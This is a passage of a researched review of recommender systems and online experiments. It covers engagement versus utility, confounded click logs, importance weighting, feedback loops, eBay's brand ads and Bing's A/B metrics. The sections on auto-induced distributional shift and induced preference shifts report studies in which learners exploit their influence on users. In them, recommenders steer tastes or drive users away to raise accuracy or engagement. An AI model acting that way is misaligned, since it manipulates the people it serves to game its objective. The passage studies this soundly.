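In each round the platform shows two items, and the user chooses one of them or does something else. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everybody, compared with 0 for doing something else. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans, so that their average value over all users is zero. For example, if one user in 1,000 is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that fan. Each item's appeal also varies somewhat at random, so choices are not fully predictable.

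A platform that shows only popular items gets a user to choose something in 84% of rounds. Fans who see a niche item will choose it almost every time, so finding them adds at most 16 percentage points to their engagement, however much they enjoy the item. Finding fans requires exploration, which means showing items that the system does not currently rate highest in order to learn about those items. Replacing one popular item with a niche one lowers other users' chance of choosing something from 84% to 76%. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show niche items.

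The paper compares this with a policy that starts by showing everybody one item of each kind and returns to popular items once a user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. The formulas imply that this switch takes little more than one round for most users. The loss of engagement depends on the discount factor, which is how much the platform values each round relative to the one before. At 0.99, which means the platform looks roughly 100 rounds ahead, engagement falls by 0.12% and average utility rises by 53%. If the platform values only the present round, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29%.

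This policy would fail an A/B test judged on engagement, and it would look especially bad in a short test because the exploration comes first.

Nearly all of the 53% gain, however, goes to the one user in 1,000 whose value per round jumps from about 2 to about 999, while everyone else loses slightly. If such fans were more common, the problem would largely disappear, because their extra clicks would make up for those lost to exploration. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model's formulas put this threshold at about one fan in 160 users. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes that the platform did not know in advance. A simple trial period with mixed recommendations again reduced engagement only a little and added a lot of utility, provided that few people liked the niche items. Besbes and colleagues did not model boredom, changing tastes or the inconsistent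 preferences that drive Kleinberg and colleagues' results.

### Systems that change their users

In the models so far, what users want stays fixed. But a recommender can also improve its score by changing the people who supply the feedback. Suppose a site has 100 users, and its model predicts clicks correctly 80% of the time for half of them and 50% of the time for the other half. Overall accuracy is 65%. If 40 of the less predictable users get annoyed and leave, accuracy among the remaining 60 rises to 75%, even though the model is no better at predicting either group.

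*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Either the mix of users changes, as in this example, or the same users become interested in different things. Such changes aren't necessarily bad, since a collision alarm that prevents crashes also changes its own data. The worry is that a system could benefit from a change that nobody wanted.

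A simple learner may never discover this opportunity, because training rewards it only for the current prediction. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive that goes undiscovered in this way "hidden". They used a small game to test whether it stays hidden. In the game, cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a whole point. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. A learner that maximises only its present reward should defect, and ordinary training produced learners that almost always did.

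The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still trained only on its immediate reward, because the outer loop kept those whose earlier behaviour had made their present situation easier. Setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards does not always prevent cooperation, even without an outer loop. Another common algorithm with this setting kept cooperating in three of five runs.

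Platforms also have an outer loop, because they test different versions of a system and keep whichever scores better. By the same reasoning, a test that lasts long enough for users to change, or for some of them to leave, could favour a version that changes users in profitable ways, even if its model only predicts the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also made interests drift faster and further. The audience usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Moving the learners between different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the game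 but not in the recommender. The experiment shows that a stronger search for accuracy can exploit a recommender's influence on its users where that influence exists. It does not show that news sites change people, because the researchers wrote that influence into the simulation.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked more closely at changing tastes. They simulated users who gradually adapt to what they expect to see, and who behave more predictably if they have certain tastes. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers scored the items that users picked by the users' current tastes, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations:

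| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three scores in the objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the short-term one by steering users to tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by those users' original tastes, the items they picked had slightly negative value. Putting all three scores in the objective largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though few companies would consider it small.

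This outcome was likely because the researchers deliberately chose a simulated setting in which the long-term system would act on its incentive. It is also unclear what to compare the changes with. Original tastes are a poor standard for someone who has happily learned to like jazz, and a random feed only roughly approximates life without a recommender. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when people's preferences can change, and finds that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

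Users can also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who adjust how much they engage with recommendations, and compares how far their opinions drift under different strategies.

### Do real recommenders reshape preferences?

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2022 simulation study, has argued that click-maximising recommenders already make real users more extreme and so more predictable. He said in his BBC Reith Lectures that designers had expected the algorithms only to show people more of what they already liked (New Statesman, 2021).

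The simulations support part of this argument by showing that the incentive can exist and that some training methods will find it. But changing someone's tastes takes many recommendations, and each one immediately gets a click or doesn't. The short-term gain from showing people what they already want may far outweigh any later gain from making them predictable. Extreme political content might also get more clicks from the start. A short-sighted system would then promote it too, and people could end up with extreme views without any system having learned that such people are easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences there was in practice.

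*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews the field and reports that experiments with real people have given mixed results. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube, and slanted recommendations had little effect on political views. But according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is very short for a process that is supposed to take months. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also warned that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

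*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combined a model with interactive tests on hundreds of people, in which rankings changed as participants responded. It found that rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings both made the outcome more extreme.

The best evidence from a working platform is in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on shifted opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also raised the share who followed conservative accounts from 8.0% to 11.7%. Turning the algorithm off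 had no detectable political effect on people who had been using it. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues partly attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users follow. Users exposed to the algorithm start following political activists and keep following them after it is turned off, so the chronological feed keeps showing them similar posts. That may also be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no effect on attitudes. The asymmetry could also arise because the two groups differed from the start. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and such people may respond differently.

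The experiment shows that a feed can have lasting effects on what people think and whom they follow, which is much of what Russell's critics doubted. It does not establish his mechanism, because the researchers did not test whether users became easier to predict, and the algorithm could have promoted the same posts just because they attracted engagement at the time.

Behaviour can also change for an outside reason and then persist because the system learns from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender adjusted their feeds to match the interests it inferred from this. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, an effect the platform would have missed by measuring only the immediate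 results.

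## Operating data: what a system can and cannot learn from its own logs

A platform can choose a sensible measure and still draw the wrong conclusions from it, because its own software's choices shape what the logs record. The logs mainly cover items the model already rated highly, and the highest-rated items also got the best places on the page. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) points out that people pay more attention to higher places, so a shop's ranking model skews the data in favour of its existing rankings.

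Suppose two tents are equally good, but the one at the top of the page gets 50 clicks and the one in tenth position gets 10. A model refit to the raw counts would rate the first tent five times as highly and keep it at the top. Engineers can correct for this if they know how much attention each position gets, but other distortions are harder to spot.

### Confounding in Bing's click data

Confounding is a misleading association between two quantities that arises because something else affects both. Bottou and colleagues encountered it at Bing when they considered adding an input to the click model, which did not account for the other ads on the page. They wanted to know whether the predicted click rate of the top ad would help predict clicks on the ad just below it.

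They took three hours of search pages that had at least two ads above the search results. From these they drew 2,000 pages on which the model gave the top ad less than a 15% chance of a click, and 2,000 on which it gave the top ad at least 15%. The second ad got more clicks in the latter group, 7.5% against 6.2%, as if a strong top ad helped its neighbour. Then they split each group by the model's prediction for the second ad itself:

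| Prediction for top ad | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Where the second ad's prediction was low | Where the second ad's prediction was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 124 of 2,000 (6.2%) | 92 of 1,823 (5.0%) | 32 of 176 (18.2%) |
| 15% or more | 149 of 2,000 (7.5%) | 71 of 1,500 (4.7%) | 78 of 500 (15.6%) |

(The published counts in the first row are one page short, and the paper rounds some of the percentages slightly differently.)

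In both subgroups, the second ad had a lower click rate when the top ad was strong. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the two rows contain different mixes of pages. Only 9% of the pages in the first row had a promising second ad, compared with 25% in the second row. With the second row's mix, the first row's click rate would have been 0.75 × 5.0% + 0.25 × 18.2%, or about 8.3%, which is higher than the second row's 7.5%.

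According to Bottou and colleagues, the most likely common cause is what the user wants. Somebody who searches for "car insurance" is probably more likely to click an ad, wherever it appears, than somebody who searches for "common cause principle". On the car-insurance page, the model predicts many clicks for the top ad, and the second ad also gets more clicks, though neither causes the other. Comparing pages with similar predictions for the second ad removes some of this difference in intention. The comparison suggests that a strong top ad takes clicks from the ad below.

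This is only a suggestion, though, because the samples are so small that none of the three differences in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Bottou and colleagues also warn that another, unrecorded cause could reverse the conclusion again.

If the suggestion is right, a model with the new input would predict clicks more accurately, but using it could reduce Bing's clicks and revenue. An ad appears above the search results only if its score (its bid times its predicted click rate) exceeds a minimum. Say the minimum is 0.11, and an ad in second place bids $2 with a predicted click rate of 6%. Its score is 0.12, so it appears above the results. The new model correctly lowers the prediction to 5%, the score drops to 0.10, and the ad moves to the sidebar, where perhaps 1% of people click it. Over 10,000 pages, the ad now gets 100 clicks instead of 500.

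The company had tuned the minimum to the old model's estimates. Engineers could lower it to compensate, but they cannot work out the resulting clicks and revenue from the table, because the log contains no pages that the new model laid out.

### Reweighting the log

Deliberate randomness solves part of this problem. If the software chooses between two ads by chance, differences between users can't explain why one person saw ad A and another saw ad B. If it also records the probability of each choice, analysts can use the old log to estimate how a different policy (a rule for choosing what to show) would have performed. The method is called importance weighting:

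estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ × new(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / old(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of records, *y*ᵢ is the outcome (1 for a click and 0 for no click), *a*ᵢ is the ad shown, and *x*ᵢ is what the system had recorded about the user and the page. The fraction is the new policy's probability of showing that ad divided by the old policy's probability of showing it.

Suppose the old policy shows ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1. In 10,000 page views, A appears 9,000 times and gets 180 clicks, and B appears 1,000 times and gets 40, so the overall click rate is 2.2%. To estimate the rate if each ad had appeared half the time, we give each click on A a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each click on B a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted clicks total 100 + 200 = 300, so the estimate is 3%, which is correct because A's click rate is 2% and B's is 4%. The same calculation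 works when the probabilities differ from page to page, such as when the new policy would show B mainly to people on phones.

The method is unreliable when the old policy rarely showed B. If the probability of showing B were one in 1,000, B would appear about 10 times and each click on it would have a weight of 500. A single click would raise the estimated click rate by 5 percentage points, so the result would depend mostly on luck.

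If the old policy never showed B, its logs contain no records of B to reweight. Showing A half the time would contribute 1 percentage point to the new policy's click rate, and showing B the other half could contribute anywhere from 0 to 50 points. The new policy's click rate could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 51%, and collecting 100 times as much data under the old policy would not narrow that range.

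Bottou and colleagues discard records with extreme weights and then calculate the most that those records could have contributed to the estimate. This lets them distinguish uncertainty caused by having too few records, which more of the same data would reduce, from uncertainty caused by not having tried something. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes similar precautions in a system that decides when to bring in shopping content. The system learns from data in which a 50/50 random split fixes the probabilities, and it drops records with extreme weights during training.

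Bottou and colleagues tested their method on the minimum score that ads need to appear above Bing's search results. For five weeks, the software multiplied the minimum on each page by a random number, which averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The log of 22 million pages let them estimate what any moderately higher or lower minimum would have done. One of these estimates closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic on which the minimum was actually about 18% lower. The uncertainty grew sharply for minimums outside the range that the random numbers had covered.

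This is strong evidence that a log with built-in randomness can be used to answer "what if" questions about immediate clicks. But the software drew a new random number for every page, so the same person could see a high minimum on one search and a low one on the next. So the data can't show whether someone who sees too many ads for a month starts to ignore them, or how advertisers would change their bids.

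### What exploration costs

The randomness at Bing did little harm. Compared with ordinary traffic, it slightly increased the number of ads above the results and had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue. But the software was only making small changes to a setting. Exploration does more harm when a video platform gives screen space to new videos whose quality its model can't yet predict, because many of them will turn out to be worse than the videos they replaced.

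*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary A/B tests of exploration on one of the largest short-video platforms often show no effect on engagement or a negative one. The tests measure the harm but miss much of the benefit, because users in the exploring group sit through the bad videos, while the good ones they discover can then be recommended to the other group too.

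Sharing training data between test groups can also distort tests that are not about exploration. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) discusses a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent content to one group. That group's clicks became training data about recent content, and this data influenced what the comparison group saw because both groups shared it.

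Su and colleagues solved this by splitting the videos as well as the users. Each group had, for example, 5% of the users, who could see only that group's 5% of the videos. One group got the normal recommender, and the other got a version that reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a certain number of positive responses, it had to compete without the reserved slots, and only responses after that point counted.

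Within a week of losing the help, 119% more videos in the exploring group than in the other group had passed 100 positive responses, and 59% more had passed 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more passed each of the higher thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million. The gain among the biggest hits matters most because it means the old recommender had been failing to surface some very popular videos as well as many minor ones. The gap between the groups also grew over time, because creators whose videos got a chance went on to make more successful ones.

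These results show that more videos found an audience, but not that users were better off. To connect the two, Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week experiment that hid a random share of videos from some users. They counted how many people came back each day and had a satisfying visit, using a model's predictions of survey answers to measure satisfaction. They concluded that a larger pool of successful videos improves the long-term user experience.

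### Self-reinforcing loops

A system that doesn't explore can keep reinforcing its early predictions, because it trains on the clicks those predictions produced. The resulting harm is difficult to measure on a real platform because nobody can observe the same users without the recommender, so much of the research relies on simulation.

The best-known simulation is in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). It modeled communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. Items near the top of the list got more attention. The paper compares four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that used each user's true tastes.

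The measure of similarity between two users' choices was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two people have each chosen 10 films and have five in common, their similarity is 5/15, or about 0.33. People with similar tastes should end up with similar films, so the question was whether the recommenders produced more similarity than the ideal system did.

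When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. All four types of recommender made users more alike than they should have been when retrained at every step. This effect kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users got out of their choices. Users who got the least out of the system tended to be those whose behaviour had converged the most.

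The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. The simulated users could judge about 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so a recommender could help them mainly by putting good items where they would see them. Retraining also may not explain the whole difference, because the recommenders trained once started with 50 steps of data and the retrained ones with only 10. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison in a simulation based on records of where city residents went. It runs each algorithm with and without retraining and keeps everything else the same. If, for example, 30% of venues end up with no visitors when the algorithm is retrained and 20% when it is not, the loop accounts for a third of the empty venues.

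Chaney and colleagues also warn that when engineers compare new designs using a log produced by one kind of recommender, the results favour similar recommenders. MovieLens, a film-recommendation site whose public data many researchers use, bases its suggestions on the ratings of people with similar tastes, so that approach will probably look good on MovieLens data. Importance weighting can help here too. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the training data could make users both less alike and better off. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, developed a fuller correction of this kind and also tested it in simulations, including one based on MovieLens ratings.

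Chaney's simulated users never change their tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when tastes change. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). When interest in an item is self-reinforcing, each click raises μ by a small amount and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount.

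At μ = 0, the user is equally likely to click or not. At μ = 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. With steps of 0.01, it takes about 280 showings on average to get from μ = 1 to μ = 3, where the user clicks 95% of the time. A user who starts below zero tends to drift the other way, towards never clicking. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if the system keeps showing an item forever, interest in it eventually passes any limit.

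A perfectly accurate model that always shows the user's current favourites speeds up the drift toward extreme interests. In the simulations, it quickly narrowed the user's interests to five items out of 100. Adding a little randomness sped up the drift further, because it exposed the user to items that reinforced themselves even faster, while adding a lot slowed it. Even completely random recommendations eventually led to extreme interests. The best remedy was to continually add and try new items, so that the system never had to show any single item indefinitely.

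This result assumes that users never get bored. If interest in tents fades after the twentieth tent, it settles down, as it does in another version of Jiang and colleagues' model. Click data alone doesn't easily show which version fits a given person, because when somebody clicks on more and more tents, their interest may be growing or the system may have got better at finding tents they like.

Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies. One found that the range of films MovieLens offered users, and the range they watched, narrowed over time. The other found that Facebook users' own choices limited the political variety of what they read more than the algorithm did. At Pinterest, the system for shopping content triggered slightly less often each month, which may have been a feedback effect, but its engineers saw no sign of harm in the engagement figures.

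Loops can also do some good. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that a loop that makes popular items more popular can bring a very good item to more people. A recommender can also broaden what each person sees while concentrating overall demand, an effect that *The Diversity Paradox revisited* traces to research from 2009. If a bookshop recommends the same three bestsellers to readers who each used to buy only one local author, every reader discovers new writers, but the bestsellers take a larger share of sales.

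*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) concludes that researchers still don't thoroughly understand how these feedback loops work in the long run. It recommends measuring outcomes every time a platform retrains its recommender, which outsiders can't do unless they have access to the platform.

### eBay turns off its ads

Advertisers can misread their own logs in the same way. eBay used to pay search engines to show its ads on searches that included its name, such as "eBay shoes". These ads looked excellent by the usual measures. Many people clicked them, and the auction charged less per click for ads that were clicked often.

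*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) tested whether ads shown to people searching for eBay by name brought in anyone who would not have come anyway. In 2012, eBay turned off these ads on MSN, Microsoft's web portal, for several weeks. Clicks to eBay from MSN were 5.6% lower after the ads stopped (reported in the paper's supplement). To account for seasonal changes in traffic, the researchers compared these clicks with those from Google, where eBay was still advertising. They found no measurable short-term benefit from the ads on eBay's own name. For paid search in general, returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested.

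The explanation is similar to the one for Bing's second ad. People who type "eBay shoes" already want to visit eBay. They click the ad if it appears at the top of the page, and otherwise click eBay's free link a little further down. Their intention causes both the search that triggers the ad and the visit.

*Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) reports results from earlier Bing experiments on ads that companies run on searches for their own names. When no competing ads were on the page, a company that treated every ad click in its log as a gain would have concluded that the ad raised the probability of a visit to its site by 40 percentage points. The true increase was 1.4 points. Suppose 1,000 people search for a company's name and it pays 10 cents a click. It pays $40 for 400 clicks but gains only 14 extra visits, at about $2.86 each.

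The click counts were accurate, but the log didn't record what the same people would have done without the ad, so an advertiser had to turn the ads off to find out. Refitting a click model to more of these clicks would only have made it better at predicting clicks.

eBay stopped advertising on its own name and saved more than $50 million a year. The result does not apply to every company, however, because eBay had no serious competitors bidding for the top slot on those searches. When a competitor's ad does take the top slot, it draws away about 18% of the clicks, compared with 2 or 3% from a lower slot. A company in that position may have good reason to keep paying.

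Other companies could have run the same test through the ordinary bidding page, without any programming. The eBay study got wide press coverage in March 2013, and Rao and Simonov used several years of Bing data to see how advertisers responded. Among firms that, like eBay, rarely faced competing ads, about 11% stopped advertising on their own names. Rao and Simonov detected no rise in the sudden on-off changes in advertising that would indicate an experiment.

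Of 395 firms with little competition, 72% already had the data to estimate the effect of their advertising, because they had changed it sharply at least once. Firms whose ads did almost nothing were no more likely to stop advertising than firms whose ads worked. Some may have kept their ads to discourage competitors, who were 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise when the brand itself did not. Rao and Simonov also suspect a conflict of interest, since the marketing managers who would have to run the test could lose part of their budget if it showed that they had wasted money.

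## Short randomised tests: real gains, and metrics that rose when quality fell

Platforms experiment constantly, though advertisers may rarely do so. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year. One of the most profitable took place at Bing. In 2012, an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text beneath them. The change needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority, and it went unused for more than six months.

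An engineer at Bing tried longer ad headlines in an A/B test. Within hours, the new version was earning so much that it set off an automatic alert. Such an alert usually means that something has broken, but this gain was real. The change was the best idea for raising revenue in Bing's history. It increased revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without hurting Bing's main measures of user experience.

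Quick, cheap tests are valuable because people are bad at guessing which changes will work. Only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing had positive results. Microsoft spent more than $25 million to show Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's search results, but this barely changed engagement or revenue.

*Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that a successful change at Bing typically improved a key metric by 0.1% to 1%, and that perhaps one experiment in 500 was a breakthrough. At that rate, most apparent breakthroughs would be false alarms. If 500 ideas include one real breakthrough, a typical test has an 80% chance of detecting it, but at the usual 5% significance level about 25 of the other ideas will also seem to work by luck, so only about 3% of the apparent breakthroughs are real.

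Bing therefore repeats tests that give surprising results. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that seemed to improve one of Bing's main satisfaction metrics, which few experiments improve. The team ran it again with twice the traffic and the effect disappeared. Another test found that a subtle change to the colours of Bing's text helped people find what they wanted faster. That result held when the company repeated the test on 32 million users.

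### Better recommendations on Netflix

Netflix periodically tests many changes together, which shows whether the gains from separate tests add up. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, which ran on about 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other got each improvement as Netflix released it, such as a new model design or different weights for plays and thumbs-up ratings.

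The group with the updates watched 0.37% more hours, played something on 0.21% more days and tried 1.2% more titles. The updated recommender showed fewer of the biggest hits and more moderately popular titles, and viewing shifted the same way. Aridor and colleagues think this is because the hits already reached the people who wanted them, while moderately popular titles, unlike very obscure ones, had enough viewers for a better model to predict who else would like them.

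It is less clear whether people liked what they watched any better. The number of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes, or in full if shorter, rose by 1.3%, and the number of positive ratings they gave rose by 0.57%. But both fell slightly as a share of the titles they played. One likely reason is that the better recommendations persuaded people to start some extra titles they cared about less.

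The total value of Netflix's recommender is harder to test, because the company would have to give many subscribers a much worse one. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated it with a model of what about 2 million American subscribers watched over 35 days. They defined engagement as the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. According to the model, engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the method it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended whatever is most popular, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

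The researchers checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million subscribers each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of some others. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a 0.86 correlation with their actual switching. This is good evidence that the model predicts well for changes of the size Netflix routinely makes. The 12% and 16% figures extrapolate to a much bigger change, which the experiment did not test.

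All of these results are about viewing, which is itself a proxy. Netflix optimises plays and ratings because it expects them to predict whether subscribers will stay, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to estimate how much better off viewers are. Subscribers pay every month and can cancel, so extra viewing on Netflix is probably better evidence of value than extra scrolling on a free feed. But viewing also rises when someone watches two more episodes than they meant to.

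### The bug that made Bing more money

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Microsoft's executives had two main long-term goals for Bing: a bigger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. The bug appeared to help with both. Revenue grew faster than queries, so revenue per search rose by roughly 18%. The bug raised revenue more than twice as much as the headline change that became Bing's best idea.

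People who did not find what they wanted tried again with different words, and each attempt counted as another query. The ads became more relevant compared with the bad results around them, so more people clicked them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money at first, but gradually loses customers. If Bing had kept whichever version scored better on these two metrics, it would have had a reason to make its search results worse.

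Random assignment worked properly here, since the poor results did cause the extra queries and clicks, but it would have been a mistake to treat those increases as signs of success.

Other Bing experiments showed a pattern similar to the bug's. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, compared Bing's metrics with experts' verdicts on whether the changes tested in more than 100 past experiments were good for users. The experts had based their verdicts on user studies and feedback as well as the metrics. They usually judged changes that increased queries per user or the click rate on ads to be bad for users. The experts had picked the experiments for being interesting, so the pattern may be weaker in Bing's ordinary tests.

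Sometimes a metric rises only because the software counts better. In another Bing experiment, engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result. The site became slightly slower, but recorded clicks went up. When the next page starts to load, some browsers cancel the message that reports the click, and Safari sometimes lost more than half of these messages. The delay gave more of them time to arrive, so recorded clicks could rise even if people clicked no more than before.

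### Choosing what to count

A search engine that people like should eventually get more queries, so query share was a reasonable long-term goal. To find a short-term metric that would serve it, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the total can rise when people are less satisfied:

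| | Normal results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.8 |
| Queries per session | 2 | 2.25 |
| Total queries | 20,000 | 22,050 |

The number of users can't help choose between versions because the experimenters set the size of each group. A rise in queries per session often means that people are struggling, but a fall is ambiguous because they may have found the answer sooner or given up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret because satisfied people come back more often, and it is the only number in the table that falls when the results get worse.

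Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion, the measure it used to decide whether a new version had won. Revenue still mattered, but a change was supposed to raise it without reducing engagement metrics such as sessions per user. The longer ad headlines met a similar condition, since they raised revenue without hurting the user-experience metrics.

The choice assumes that a better experience will also attract new users, which no such test can check. It also suits search better than entertainment. Most people use a search engine to get something done, so a return visit suggests that it worked last time. Return visits to a video app are harder to interpret, because someone who opens it 20 times a day may love it or may be trying to stop.

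### The price of a better metric

*Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) lists two qualities a good test metric needs. It should rise when a change helps users and fall when a change harms them, and it should be sensitive enough for a test to detect the difference. Sessions per user does well on the first but has poor sensitivity.

One reason is that people's need to search hardly changes from week to week, so Bing mostly has to win extra sessions from another search engine. Few changes are good enough to do that during a short test. Dmitriev and Wu counted how often each common metric moved significantly in the direction of the experts' verdict, and sessions per user came last.

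Statistics make this worse. By a standard rule, the smallest percentage change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

4 × CV / √*n*

where *n* is the number of users in each group and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the metric divided by its average. Suppose the CV is 1, so that users typically differ from the average by about as much as the average itself. A test then needs 160,000 users in each group to detect a 1% change, and 16 million to detect a change of 0.1%. A tenth of the effect takes a hundred times as many users.

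Running a test for longer usually makes its result more precise, because more people visit the site in a month than in a week, but it does not help much with sessions per user. Over 31 days at Bing, the differences between users in number of sessions grew faster than the average number, which almost cancelled the benefit of the extra users. The only way to get a more precise result is to include more users each day, and according to Kohavi and colleagues, even Bing does not have enough traffic to measure changes in this metric with high certainty.

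*Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, describes a partial remedy. Users' behaviour before a test predicts much of the variation between them during it. Removing that predictable variation cut the variance of Bing's metrics by about half, so a test could reach the same precision with about half the users.

Some changes do increase sessions per user. Bing once blocked malware that added extra ads to its pages on users' computers. In a test on 3.8 million affected users, blocking it led people to come back more often, find results faster and bring in more revenue. But a company that accepted only changes with such a clear benefit would reject most of its small improvements.

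Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* recommends using sessions per user mainly as a guardrail, a metric that a change must not damage. In a well-tuned product, sessions per user is hard to raise but easy to lower. For everyday decisions, teams use more sensitive proxies. One is the time until a user clicks a result and then stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds, which suggests the page was useful. This measure agreed with the experts' verdicts three times as often as the time to any click. Even so, a rule that counts only clicks would penalise Bing for showing the time in Rome at the top of the page, since users who get their answer there don't need to click.

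Guardrails need large samples too. In a test on the MSN home page, page views rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. The team could not conclude that page views had stayed the same, because the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. A guardrail test with such low sensitivity would miss a change that reduced visits by 1%, and ten such changes in a row would reduce them by nearly 10%.

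A change can also improve one metric while worsening another. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) gives examples from the short-video platform ShareChat, where a new version might produce fewer but longer sessions, or slightly more skips but also slightly more shares. One response is to learn from past experiments which combination of quick measurements best predicts the long-term goal.

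### Groups that share a system

As the exploration tests on short videos showed, an A/B test can mislead when both groups train the same model.

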